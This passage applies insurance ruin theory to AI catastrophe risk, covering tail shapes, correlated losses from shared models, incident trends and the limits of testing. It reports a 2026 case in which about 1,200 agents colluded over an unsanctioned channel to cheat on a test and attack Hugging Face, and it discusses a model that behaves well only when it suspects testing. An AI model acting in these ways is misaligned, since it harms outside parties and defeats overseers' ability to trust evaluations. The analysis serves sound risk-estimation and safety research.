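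The decisive and accumulative hypotheses loosely resemble the two paths to ruin. A decisive catastrophe is like a single enormous claim. In light-tailed ruin, bad luck drains the surplus of an insurer that is profitable on average, whereas an accumulative catastrophe might need no bad luck if society repairs damage more slowly than AI causes it. Society would then be more like an insurer whose premiums fall short of its expected claims. A larger initial buffer would only delay failure, and the remedy would be to reduce the harms or speed up recovery.

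The harms in an accumulative catastrophe might also make one another worse, which would violate the assumption that they simply sum. The final stage could be sudden, and people might then mistake the last event for the whole cause.

Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, studies sudden changes in a toy model. Some quantity, such as the computing power given to an AI system, fluctuates at random. The system causes a loss only when this quantity rises above a critical threshold and the system jumps to a new state. Perrier concludes that the losses have a Pareto-like tail.

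Whether small fluctuations produce heavy-tailed losses depends on how the loss varies beyond the threshold. If the loss is inversely proportional to the distance past the threshold, a loss above y requires the quantity to land within a distance of order 1/y beyond it. The probability of such a loss is then roughly proportional to 1/y, even if the fluctuations are normally distributed. But if the loss grows in proportion to the distance, it has the same kind of tail as the fluctuations, so light-tailed fluctuations give light-tailed losses. Perrier's theorem does not distinguish between these two cases, and the model uses no data. It shows that small fluctuations could produce heavy-tailed losses, which is a reason to look for thresholds in AI systems but not evidence that they exist.

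### Evidence on which regime holds

The evidence that AI agents can cause correlated harm is stronger than the evidence for any particular tail of the loss distribution. Much of it comes from insurers, who have to decide what to cover before they have long records of losses. Trout and colleagues, who include insurers and AI researchers, report that incidents involving the most advanced AI systems fell by about 80% per unit of use from 2023 to 2025. An index of incidents roughly doubled each year, while an index of use grew by about 350% a year. The trend is encouraging, but they warn that the data are noisy and mix very different kinds of incident. The incident index also measures how often harm occurs, not how large it is.

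The section "Signs of Thickening Tails" argues that the worst AI incidents are becoming more severe. In 2022 an airline's chatbot invented a refund policy. In 2025 a solar company sued Google, saying that false statements in AI-generated search results had cost it contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. Families have since brought a growing number of wrongful-death suits against AI companies.

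The number of incidents roughly quadrupled between 2023 and 2025, which by itself should increase the largest loss. If the loss distribution stays the same, the largest loss typically becomes about 1.6 times as large for a power law with α = 3, and 4 times as large for α = 1. The increase from a refund to a multimillion-dollar lawsuit is far larger. It could reflect the more consequential work that people now give to AI systems, or more attention from lawyers and journalists.

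But the largest harms can grow without the distribution becoming heavy-tailed. If every harm became a thousand times larger, an exponential distribution would still be exponential. Failure would become much more likely for anyone whose margin had not grown too, but it would still happen through a steady decline. Trout and colleagues say only that losses "could become heavy-tailed" if people make little effort to control the largest ones.

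The length of task that an agent can complete alone doubles roughly every four months, which would make it 64 times as long after two years. Records of harm from two years ago therefore describe very different agents, so collecting data for longer helps less than it would for an insurer whose claims keep the same distribution.

#### Shared models and shared failures

The argument that losses are dependent is more direct. Trout and colleagues report that three providers supply the underlying models for over 80% of business deployments. A defect in one model could therefore cause losses at thousands of companies at once.

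Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 companies that each have a 1% chance per year of losing 1 unit. If the losses are independent, the yearly total is usually within about 20 of 100, and a total above 200 practically never happens. If all the companies use the same model and a defect in it causes all the losses, the total is 10,000 in one year out of 100 on average and zero in the rest. The expected loss is the same in both cases, but the insurer needs a much larger reserve in the second, and adding more customers with the same model does not spread the risk.

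*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions. It similarly concludes that dependence on a few underlying models is the clearest new obstacle to insuring AI. Most other threats resemble familiar ones, such as professional errors or computer break-ins. The comparison uses insurers' public statements, so it shows how the market describes the risk, not how much companies have lost.

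A case from July 2026 shows that separating agents does not guarantee independence. While OpenAI was testing agents on a cybersecurity task, the agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research investigated. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Greenblatt reports that about 1,200 agents, each in its own isolated environment, used an unsanctioned shared channel and worked together over several days to cheat on the test.

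In ruin theory terms, this incident was one large event rather than 1,200 small ones. Estimating each agent's risk separately and adding up the results would have missed the cooperation. But the incident developed over days, so it was more like a long run of losses than a single instantaneous claim, and closer monitoring might have caught it early. We also cannot infer from one incident how the probability of harm falls as its size increases.

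#### Estimating failures too rare to observe

Developers can also test the AI system instead of waiting for losses, usually by running it on many inputs or asking a team to search for inputs that make it misbehave. If the model passes all N independent tests, its failure rate could still be as high as about 3/N, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below one in a million therefore takes about 3 million tests without a failure, and the result applies only to inputs like those tested.

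Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* raises the possibility that a model with harmful aims might behave well whenever it suspects a test. Its harms in testing and in use would then follow different distributions, contrary to the fourth premise, and additional ordinary tests might not reveal the difference.

The centre proposes to estimate the probability of a catastrophic output without finding one. Researchers would mathematically describe the typical range of values inside the network, work out how each layer changes that range, and calculate how much probability ends up on catastrophic outputs. For example, if a catastrophe requires 20 internal features to be active at once, and each is independently active 1% of the time, the probability is 0.01²⁰, or 1 in 10⁴⁰.

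That figure holds only if the features are independent. If all 20 become active for the same reason, the probability could be as high as 1%. Similarly, a large loss may need many separate pieces of bad luck or only one. In the experiments the centre describes, its methods had not yet done better than importance sampling, the general name for the reweighted simulations that estimate small ruin probabilities. Both approaches estimate the probability of a defined catastrophe. To tell a light tail from a heavy one, researchers would also need to know how that probability changes as the harm gets larger.
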